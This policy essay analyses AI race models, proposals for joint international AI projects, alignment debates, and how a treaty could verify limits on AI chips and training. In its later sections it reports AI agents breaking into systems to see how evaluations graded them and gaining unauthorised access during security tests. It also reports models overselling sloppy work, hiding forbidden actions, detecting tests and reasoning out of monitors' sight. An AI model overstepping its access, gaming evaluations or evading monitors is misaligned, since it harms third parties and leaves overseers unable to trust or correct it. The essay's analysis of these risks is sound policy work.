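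The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. They use r = 0.4, the result for the two teams above.

| Residual technical risk (q) | Total risk with the race | Total risk without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

If q is 0.05, ending the race removes nearly all the danger, and a joint project looks like an excellent idea. If q is 0.9, ending the race only lowers the risk from 94% to 90%. Someone who believes q is that high should still prefer a joint project to a race, since the chance of a good outcome rises from 6% to 10%, but they have a much stronger reason to want nobody to build the system yet. So people can agree about the race and still disagree about whether to build AI together. Most of that disagreement is about the size of q, which the models cannot determine.

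The formula also implies that solving alignment would not make cooperation unnecessary. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.05 but the race continues, the total risk is still 0.43. A team in a hurry can skip an alignment method that takes months to apply, just as it can skip other precautions.

In the extended model, even a high q doesn't stop the teams from racing, because they have no option to leave the AI unbuilt. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gets a similar result for players who are free to wait. A disaster would hit winner and loser alike, so its size cancels out when a player compares deploying now with letting the other side go first. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that firms race when the danger is low but hold back when it is high enough, even without a government telling them to.

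The two models differ in what a cautious player can expect. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that the rival will press on regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning profits while they pause, and each can count on the other wanting to avoid a disaster. Companies that expect to stay in business may be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case. A government that fears losing its sovereignty to the winner is closer to Tan's, and would probably slow down only under a deal that addressed that fear.

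### How safety research can feed the race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that sharing safety research can backfire, though it seems an obvious way for states to address q even when they can agree on nothing else. In the paper's model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

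In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low and one state has a lead, both states can hold back at first if each use of the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20%. If researchers reduce that risk to 16%, both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Similarly, a safer car can encourage people to drive faster. In the formula, q has fallen but r has risen by more.

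Larger safety improvements eventually reduce the overall risk, because once states are deploying their most powerful systems, making those systems safer can only help. For the same reason, safety research is less likely to backfire when the rivals are bitter enemies, who would deploy anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a partial advance until it makes the technology much safer.

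Gan finds a milder version of the effect. If the labs kept to their old speed, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. With larger improvements, the speedup cancels up to about a third of the risk reduction. Safety still improves in Gan's higher-productivity cases, so the possible backfire is worth watching for but is not a reason to stop the research. The obvious remedy is to combine shared research with limits on what each side may deploy.

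Stafford and colleagues also find that a state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than one that is level with its rivals. It will gamble if it badly wants to win and has a decent chance with the technology it already has, but it gives up if it is hopelessly behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from human players, who chose the unsafe option more readily when they were losing. A coalition that trained much larger models than anyone else, as MacAskill proposes, might push an excluded rival into such a gamble unless it gave that rival a good reason to stay out of the race.

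These later models mostly keep the convenient assumption that a developer can eliminate the risk of disaster. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a team does this by choosing full safety (s = 1). In Stafford and colleagues' main model, a state that has fully mastered the technology cannot cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues drop the assumption in an extension, and their results about safety research and laggards largely hold.

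### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats q as a fixed number, but it depends on what people know when they build the system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for alignment research, draw resources away from it, and make it harder for the United States and China to work on it together. If so, ending the race could lower q as well as r. Suppose a deal gave researchers long enough to bring q down from 0.9 to 0.5. The total risk would then fall from 0.94 to 0.50, almost entirely because of what they learned in the extra time.

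In Gan's model, racing does harm only by making labs move faster. Each lab always spends 5% of its compute on safety, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model skimp on safety. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common limit on research, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. If the limit can delay them by at most 12 months, the risk is 47%.

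A lab that slows down alone to the pace the common rule would set achieves only about 27% of the rule's benefit. Agreements that don't limit speed don't slow the race. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six American AI and chip companies promised in September 2026 to adopt safety controls and audits. Those audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work, but each lab would still gain as much as before from going faster.

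The drop from 75% to 6% is weak evidence about the real world because Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The 75% is that group's figure for development at full speed. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the group's guess that a strong regime of safety cases would lower the risk to about 40%. With those inputs, a year of safety research removes nearly two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. When Gan instead assumes that labs learn nothing from safety research, going slower only lengthens their exposure to dangerous systems, and even perfectly coordinated labs would have no reason to slow down.

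## The argument that the technical problem remains

Gan's gloomiest case, in which labs slow down but learn nothing from their safety research, is close to how Yudkowsky and Soares picture a joint project. Their argument in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* comes down to three premises:

1. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that reliably does what its developers intend.
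2. Bringing together people who lack such a method does not give them one.
3. Building a superintelligence without such a method would very probably kill everyone.

If all three are true, a joint project that built superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, just as a private company or a single government would. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude, "It doesn't matter who's in charge." They add that a joint project would need a ban on everyone else anyway, since rivals would otherwise leave it too little time. The choice is then between a total ban and a ban that exempts one laboratory. They think the laboratory adds only the risk that it will go ahead and build superintelligence, which they consider high partly because its officials would find it hard to keep saying no.

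Premise 1 is about what people know, and premise 3 is about what would happen if they went ahead anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute accepts both. Bensinger and colleagues call extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods. But many people who accept premise 1 think disaster is much less likely. Carl Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

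The conclusion depends on whether the residual technical risk is 10% or 90%. A 10% risk would still be unsafe, but ending a race like the one in the two-team example would in that case remove most of the danger, so who was in charge would matter a great deal.

### Alchemists and engineers

Yudkowsky and Soares support premise 2 by arguing that an international collaboration of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any more than a single alchemist can. Alchemists failed because they used chemical reactions, which rearrange atoms but don't change their nuclei. The nucleus determines whether an atom is lead or gold, so more furnaces would not have helped. Physicists have since used nuclear physics, which alchemists lacked, to turn minute amounts of lead into gold in the particle collider at CERN, the collaboration whose name many AI proposals borrow.

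The comparison fits if alignment depends on a science that nobody has yet, but it misleads if engineers can make steady progress without that science, as they have with other technologies. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Engineers learned to build better boilers after earlier ones burst and killed people.

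AI developers, like the boiler engineers, get partial results. Better training produces a model that follows instructions better, and developers can measure some of the improvement. An alchemist with a better furnace still got no gold, so he couldn't tell whether he was getting closer. But when a boiler burst, there were engineers left to study the wreckage, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious failure of a superintelligence to kill everyone.

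The comparison also treats the alchemists' knowledge as fixed, though a joint project would do research as well as build AI. If the secretive alchemists had pooled their results, they might have found out sooner that their methods could not work. A joint AI project would badly need to know this about its own methods when deciding whether to stop. So premise 2 is true when a project starts, but it becomes less certain with each year of research.

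Yudkowsky and Soares seem to doubt that today's researchers would solve alignment even with much more time. They recommend investing in making adult humans more intelligent before building smarter-than-human AI. They add that people can support a shutdown without agreeing with this recommendation.

### The threshold dilemma

A commenter on an internet forum raised a related difficulty for MAGIC, a proposed consortium that would be the only body allowed to train models above a compute limit. If governments set the limit so low that crossing it is clearly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects and will resent being stopped. If governments set it so high that they cannot be sure crossing it is safe, it is unsafe for the consortium to cross it too.

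The commenter preferred a limit with no exceptions, partly because it is easier to defend. People can accept that nobody may go past a certain point, even for national security or to cure cancer. It is much harder to tell a government that the work is dangerous, so a more responsible group will do it.

This dilemma is less convincing if danger depends on how people build a system as well as on how capable it is. There could be a middle range of systems that a patient, well-guarded laboratory could build safely and a hurried company could not. The consortium's job would be to work within that range and stop at the top of it. Governments handle the most dangerous pathogens in roughly this way, by confining them to a few high-security laboratories, although such laboratories have had leaks.

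With AI, nobody knows where the middle range begins or ends. MAGIC's suggested limit was 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have since trained many models with far more compute, without a catastrophe, so the limit would have outlawed a great deal of useful and fairly safe work and caused the resentment the commenter predicted. The upper end is more worrying, because a consortium that looked for it by experiment might cause a catastrophe the first time it went too far. MAGIC's designers wanted proof of safety at each step for this reason, and the dilemma is a weak objection to a project that really would wait for proof.

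### Tegmark's objection to a coalition of democracies

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made a version of the argument in 2024 that assumes less. *The Hopium Wars* argues against the "entente" strategy that Amodei was then promoting. Under that strategy, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing.

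Tegmark thinks that China would respond by racing too, and that both sides would cut corners. He calls this a suicide race. The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but if the first AGI escapes human control, it makes no difference which side built it.

Tegmark argues that people are closer to building AGI than to working out how to align or control it. This is a claim about timing, so it could be true even if today's researchers solve alignment a decade or two too late. The objection is strongest against a coalition that excludes its main rival, because the coalition would have a reason to hurry while the technical problem was still unsolved. MacAskill's nine founders would be in that position, although he wants them to use their lead to pause. The objection is weaker against a project that included China and could wait, since Tegmark himself says that beneficial AGI would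 be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

Tegmark would require AGI to meet a numerical safety standard before anyone builds it, as well as before anyone sells it. The standard would be similar to those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. By his figures, regulators expect a jet engine to have a less than 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and a nuclear reactor a less than 0.0001% chance of melting down per year. In the meantime, companies could sell "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and that help with specific goals.

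Tegmark also challenged readers to produce a plan for aligning AGI. A commenter, Noosphere89, proposed creating large sets of artificial examples that show human values and training the model on them before or while it becomes highly capable. The commenter added that many approaches can fail so long as a few succeed. Tegmark replied that the plan contained no proofs and no quantitative limit on the risk. Two years later, developers have far more evidence about how their models behave, but they still have no such limit.

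### The state of alignment in late 2026

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, Hubinger was very worried about future AI systems, though he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close call to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would reach after ideal reflection and those that a typical person would.

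Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay, describes models that do sloppy work on difficult tasks and then oversell it, particularly when the results are hard to check. A user can test a small program by running it, but there is no such test for much of alignment research. A joint project that planned to use thousands of AI systems for safety work would therefore be relying on them where they are least trustworthy.

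In the LessWrong discussion of that essay, one commenter listed worse things that current models did not do, such as strategically covering up their mistakes or secretly trying to influence the world beyond their task. Another commenter replied that a new Anthropic model had already done one of the things on the list.

More serious failures came to light that summer. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet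 access, but a setup error gave them real access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case. A later search of about 481 million found nothing else as serious.

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model's behaviour is harder to blame on the set-up, because the testers had deliberately given it internet access. They asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The model lacked the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the 21% rate does not apply to everyday use.

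Anthropic accepts that alignment was part of the problem. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the problem to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models, so it evidently knew about them but had not fixed them.

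These models acted to complete their tasks and gave too little weight to anything else, rather than pursuing some alien goal of their own. That is milder than what Yudkowsky and Soares predict for superintelligence, but it is a failure of alignment in the ordinary sense, and it happened at a company that puts more effort into alignment than most.

### How much developers can tell in advance

A joint project would have to argue that each step was safe before taking it. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed arguments of this kind. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did have one, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company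 lists the weak points in its case. Models might hide their abilities better than it believes, or recognise more often that they are being tested, and their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

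Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

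For a joint project, the reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. If models are safe because they are weak, they will become less safe as they improve, unless the safeguards improve at least as fast. The models are improving quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. In an assessment published alongside the review, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

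Developers would worry less about how a model behaves in tests if they could look inside it and see what it was trying to do. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards a complete account of how its models work. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because full understanding has proved difficult. Work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

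Lindsey's reasons for the change are not reassuring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. So reading a model's reasoning, the easiest way to see what it is doing, is becoming less useful, and the tools that might replace it are not ready. Lindsey also mentions that AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, which is close to what the commenter in April said they don't do.

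Screening training data is another possible safeguard, but a screen can catch only the problems it recognises. A joint project might therefore be unwise to trust data from its members, or from its own AI systems, merely because the data passed screening.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, came out in February, before the summer's incidents. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review written with the help of Claude, summarises the report's findings. AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently, but they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. Models also more often distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes in evaluations than before.

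That last trend undermines much of the other evidence. Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report how their models score on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra knows of no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control.

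Premise 1 therefore holds as of December 2026, and few of the people building these systems would dispute it. Premise 3 is much less settled, because the same evidence shows that models mostly behave well and that people have noticed and survived their failures.

### The case for solving it step by step

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares often reject the idea that someone must find an alignment method before anyone builds advanced AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that people make technologies safe by building successive versions, using each one in the real world and fixing what goes wrong. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the answer, but their argument is worth considering. OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released models, watched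 for problems and patched them, not because someone discovered the solution to alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this will stop working once an AI is powerful enough that it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to do that, and the ideas then have to work the first time they are applied to a stronger one.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to go through a similar period, when they are strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and they expect people to be able to watch and correct the systems during that time.

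Barnett and colleagues also dispute the reasoning behind premise 3. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which left humans with a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can only change genes, which contain little of what a brain eventually learns, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like upbringing. A child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

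The upbringing comparison is a fair correction, but it is less reassuring than its proponents suggest. Parents and schools produce plenty of adults who know the rules and break them when a goal seems important enough, which is roughly what Claude did in the security tests. Barnett and colleagues say that the blackmail and cheating in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are human failings rather than alien ones. One reader replied that this hardly helps, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

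Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who once worked for the British government, objects to treating alignment as either solved or unsolved. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the team behind that plan, quotes him at length. He thinks societies should rely on trial and error, as they always have, and take special precautions against a few risks such as biological weapons. He doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden, uncontrollable leap, or as a single agent with drives of its own. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether alignment must be solved first, because there is no point at which it is fully solved.

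The Plan A team also predict a smooth rise in capability and want private companies to work out alignment by trial and error, but they think the rise could take only months or years. Even a smooth rise can be too fast to learn from. If it takes four months to deploy a model, discover what is wrong with it and fix the next one, a ten-year transition would allow 30 rounds of correction, and a six-month transition would allow one. So anyone who trusts trial and error has a reason to want an agreement that slows progress, unless they are confident that progress will be slow without one.

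Kapoor and Narayanan agree that companies can't yet reliably control their agents, but they would put extra money into control rather than alignment. By control they mean measures that limit what an agent can do even if its goals are wrong. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI had not used them. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capability if companies invest in it. This favors joint projects, because a well-run institution with no rivals could handle security more carefully than a company in a hurry. It is less clear that such security would contain a system much smarter than the people guarding it.

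Kapoor and Narayanan also think the summer's events support their view that AI develops continuously, because the world found out about rogue agents while the agents were still far from able to cause serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. But they admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

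Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe the same summer very differently. They emphasise that large groups of agents coordinated to cheat and acquire resources, and that the public learned only in August that things had been much worse than OpenAI's first announcements implied. Both accounts fit the facts, since the failures were visible and survivable, but the people in charge were slow to understand them.

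### What would separate the two views

Barnett and colleagues object that no behaviour could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, because bad behaviour by a model confirms it and good behaviour may be pretence. By the same reasoning, a colleague's kindness could be a cover for planned harm. A commenter on their essay answers that some dangerous behaviour can't appear until a model is capable enough to carry it out, so its absence today proves little. Both points are reasonable. Together they suggest that good behaviour by a weak model can't settle the dispute, and that it would be better to look for evidence on which the two sides would make different predictions.

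Developers could test whether safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next. Before training a new model, a company would commit to its safety methods and publish a prediction of how often the model will overstep its instructions in a given set of situations, which independent testers would then check. The engineers would have a strong case if such predictions held up over several generations, including some big jumps in ability. The alchemist comparison would be more convincing if each new generation failed in ways that the old methods had missed. So far, models have become much more obedient overall, but two faults that Anthropic had already identified reappeared in more capable models, with worse consequences.

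Blind audits would help too. One team trains a hidden fault into only some models, and a second team tries to identify which ones have it. The important results are whether auditors keep finding the faults as models become more capable, and whether tools for inspecting a model's internal activity can compensate as its written reasoning becomes less informative.

How people discover real failures also matters. If monitors keep catching them early, while the damage is small, that supports Barnett and colleagues' middle ground. If investigators keep finding them months later, or by luck, the middle ground may exist but be of little use. The fourth Anthropic incident took place in January 2026, and the company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic had missed it because of an incomplete search, not because the model was deceptive, but incomplete searches would also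 help a deceptive model avoid detection.

Ordinary testing will not settle whether a model is safe, because ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of runs. Suppose a model has the same chance p of doing something terrible on every run, independently of other runs. The chance of seeing no failure in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so after N clean runs testers can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N. At that confidence level, showing that p is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and showing that it is below one in a million, the 0.0001% that Tegmark cites for jet engines and reactors, takes about three million.

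Companies can run tests on that scale. But the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the model can distinguish the two, that assumption fails, and three million clean runs would measure only how it behaves when it detects a test. Better tests would have to be undetectable to models, or include a reliable way to determine from a model's internals whether it has detected the test. Progress on either would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's first premise more than another year of good benchmark scores.

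## The ban outside the project and how it would be checked

A joint project would need time to run tests like these, and it has that time only while no outsider is about to overtake it. Suppose the nearest outsider is L months behind and keeps working at the project's usual pace. The project can then pause for at most L months in total before the outsider catches up, so a four-month pause over one model leaves four fewer months for pauses over all later models.

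The project's lead, L, may be small. Scher and colleagues' six-month estimate was for an American pause. They think that if the United States and China paused together without restricting anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A joint US–China project with no ban on outsiders would have about the same two-year lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, expects several halts on the way to superintelligence, including some to restart training with a different design. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he was not sure that even a decade would be enough. The project could work faster to protect its lead, but then it would be racing again.

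A careful project needs a ban on advanced AI development by everyone else. In law, this ban would differ from a halt only by exempting one laboratory. To enforce it, governments would have to find the world's AI chips, monitor how people use them, and stop anyone who breaks the ban, which is nearly everything that a halt requires.

The exemption makes enforcement somewhat harder, because the laboratory's methods and models could leak to outsiders with hidden chips. But the project could share its benefits with countries that obey the ban, while they would gain less from a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift a halt once a cautious, globally monitored development project exists. If so, the same inspectors could enforce the halt first and protect the joint project later.

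Both arrangements would rely mainly on controlling chips, partly because training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and the datacentres that supply it are much easier to see than data or algorithms (United Nations, 2025).

### The terms of MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026. The United States and China would form an executive council, which could act only if both agreed. Other countries would join the treaty but would sit on the council only if those two invited them. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation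 Treaty.

The limits on training depend on how much computation a run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it and monitor it |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

For a run in the monitored range, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run.

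These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by 2025 developers had trained around 30 models with more than 10²⁵. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another at that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and guessing too high could lead to extinction.

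To enforce the limits, states would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Together they can perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, a reasonable rate for a real training run, they would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An owner could cheat by linking several small clusters, so the treaty would count chips that work together as one cluster and restrict research into training across scattered sites.

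New chips would be easier to control than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most important machines come only from the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors would monitor the factories and track each sale, and states outside the treaty would get no chips.

Inspectors would have to check how chips are used as well as where they are, because the same chips can run today's models, which is legal, or train a forbidden one. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to tell the two apart. The technical body could also restrict how fast chips exchange data, since large training runs depend on fast connections. A facility that inspectors could not verify would have to close.

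If one party suspected another of a violation, the accused state would have five days to answer. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. If other measures failed, states could use narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks against facilities developing superintelligence, but they would have to limit the harm, explain their actions publicly and end the attacks once the work stopped. A party could leave the treaty with a year's notice, and during that year the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

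These rules look easier to enforce against a small country than against the two founders, China and the United States. The council needs consensus to approve short-notice inspections and to rule on violations. Read literally, that requirement would let either founder block a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on retaliation and on its own intelligence services, which the treaty commits both countries to using. A government might take the drastic step of bombing a datacentre in a country without nuclear weapons, but bombing one in China or the United States could start a nuclear war.

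Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping existing chips shortens the time a state would need to build its first dangerous system after deciding to cheat. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a cheating state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips so that people could go on using AI, which makes the treaty easier to accept, and they rely on good monitoring to compensate for the shorter time.

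### How Plan A would find the chips

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let development continue under limits, but it needs an equally thorough count of chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to datacentres that each side's auditors could inspect.

Most existing chips are easy to find because they sit in huge datacentres, some of which use the output of entire power plants. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI computing power is in large, declarable datacentres. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The plan estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of all existing chips.

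Only a few factories can make these chips, so investigators can roughly estimate how many are missing by subtracting the chips they have found from the total produced. They would not know where the missing chips were, or how many had broken. They would also have to trust the production records, which is hardest when the factory belongs to the country they suspect. American investigators, for example, would have little independent evidence of how many chips China's own factories had made before the deal.

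Recent smuggling cases show the limits of such tracing today. Epoch AI, a research group, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, after Washington tightened its export rules. Prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips towards China, equivalent to more than 60,000 H100s at $40,000 each. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that a Singaporean cloud company has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian datacentres than it imported.

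These cases count only moderately against the 98.5% figure. Investigators noticed the gaps without help from the country where the chips were going, and under a deal both governments would have agreed to open their records. But a government that expected a deal could start hiding chips beforehand, and it would be better at hiding them than a server company's employees.

By the plan's calculation, a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems improve their successors so fast that the project gains a decisive advantage. That is surprisingly long, given what the chips could do. If the world had, for illustration, 10 million H100-equivalents, the hidden 1.5% would be 150,000. At half their peak speed, they could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four hours, and the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in MacAskill's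 design for a joint project in about five months.

So a hidden stock of that size could easily break either limit. The estimate of a decade assumes that a secret project would do research slowly, because developers need computing power for thousands of experiments as well as for the final training run. A secret project that stole good methods from the legal laboratories could skip many of those experiments, so the estimate depends on those laboratories' security. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that software advances are likely to leak to secret projects, while hardware advances are not.

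In its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. It concludes that cheating would not be worth the trouble. One reader objected that China might gain from a secret project even if it never won, because the deal would slow down the Americans. That is true only if China cares more about slowing its rival than about the limits on its own companies, but the objection is a fair reason to think a low chance of winning may not deter cheating.

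The monitoring equipment does not fully exist yet. *Introducing Plan A* says it would take one to two years to get ready. Kokotajlo estimates that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total and add 0.1–1% to the price of each new datacentre. Both costs are small compared with what companies now spend on AI.

The loss of privacy may be a bigger drawback than the expense. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that Plan A's monitoring would make it technically easy for governments to read most of what people send to AI systems, when nearly every business and politician would depend on those systems. A co-author of Plan A replied that the plan would still work if far more of this traffic were private.

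In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander defends the chip rules by comparing them to the rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspection and most other people barely notice. He adds that a January 2026 Trump administration policy on selling certain chips to China already required chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and physical security. The comparison fits tracking chips better than monitoring their use, because monitoring could give inspectors access to users' conversations, which pharmacy inspections do not involve.

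Phones and laptops are not yet a serious loophole. Alexander writes that someone evading the ban would have to link 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, and that the largest training run so far on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of the leading models' scale, even though it used AI chips.

### What inspectors can and cannot establish

Everything so far concerns objects inspectors can count or events they can record. A joint project would also have to know whether its own model was aligned, which inspectors can't determine by counting.

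| What the parties want to know | How inspectors could find out | How firm the answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a declared site has | Count them and check the sales records | Firm |
| Whether a training run stayed under the limit | Monitor what the chips do, and for how long | Firm if nobody has tampered with the monitors |
| Whether anyone has hidden chips | Compare production with the chips found; use spies and informants | Never complete |
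| Whether researchers are working on banned methods | Interview them, protect whistleblowers, examine code | A matter of judgement |
| Whether a model would pursue the intended goals when unobserved | No reliable method exists | No firm answer |

The last row is different because the evidence itself can be misleading. A capable model might behave well during an inspection and badly afterwards, which a chip cannot do unless a person interferes with it. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that developers cannot simply test for every failure that a misaligned model might conceal.

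Inspectors could still confirm that a company ran a particular safety test on the model it had declared, and that it reported the true score. This would stop companies from lying about their results, which matters in an agreement between rivals, but it would not show that a model with a good score was safe.

MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could establish that a half-trained system was on its way to that ability, so the parties would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would need to prove only that the training run was too large.

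A joint project cannot use this shortcut for its own work, because the project exists to go past the limit. Its members could enforce the ban outside the project with little knowledge of alignment, but they would have no equivalent number for deciding whether to train their own next model.

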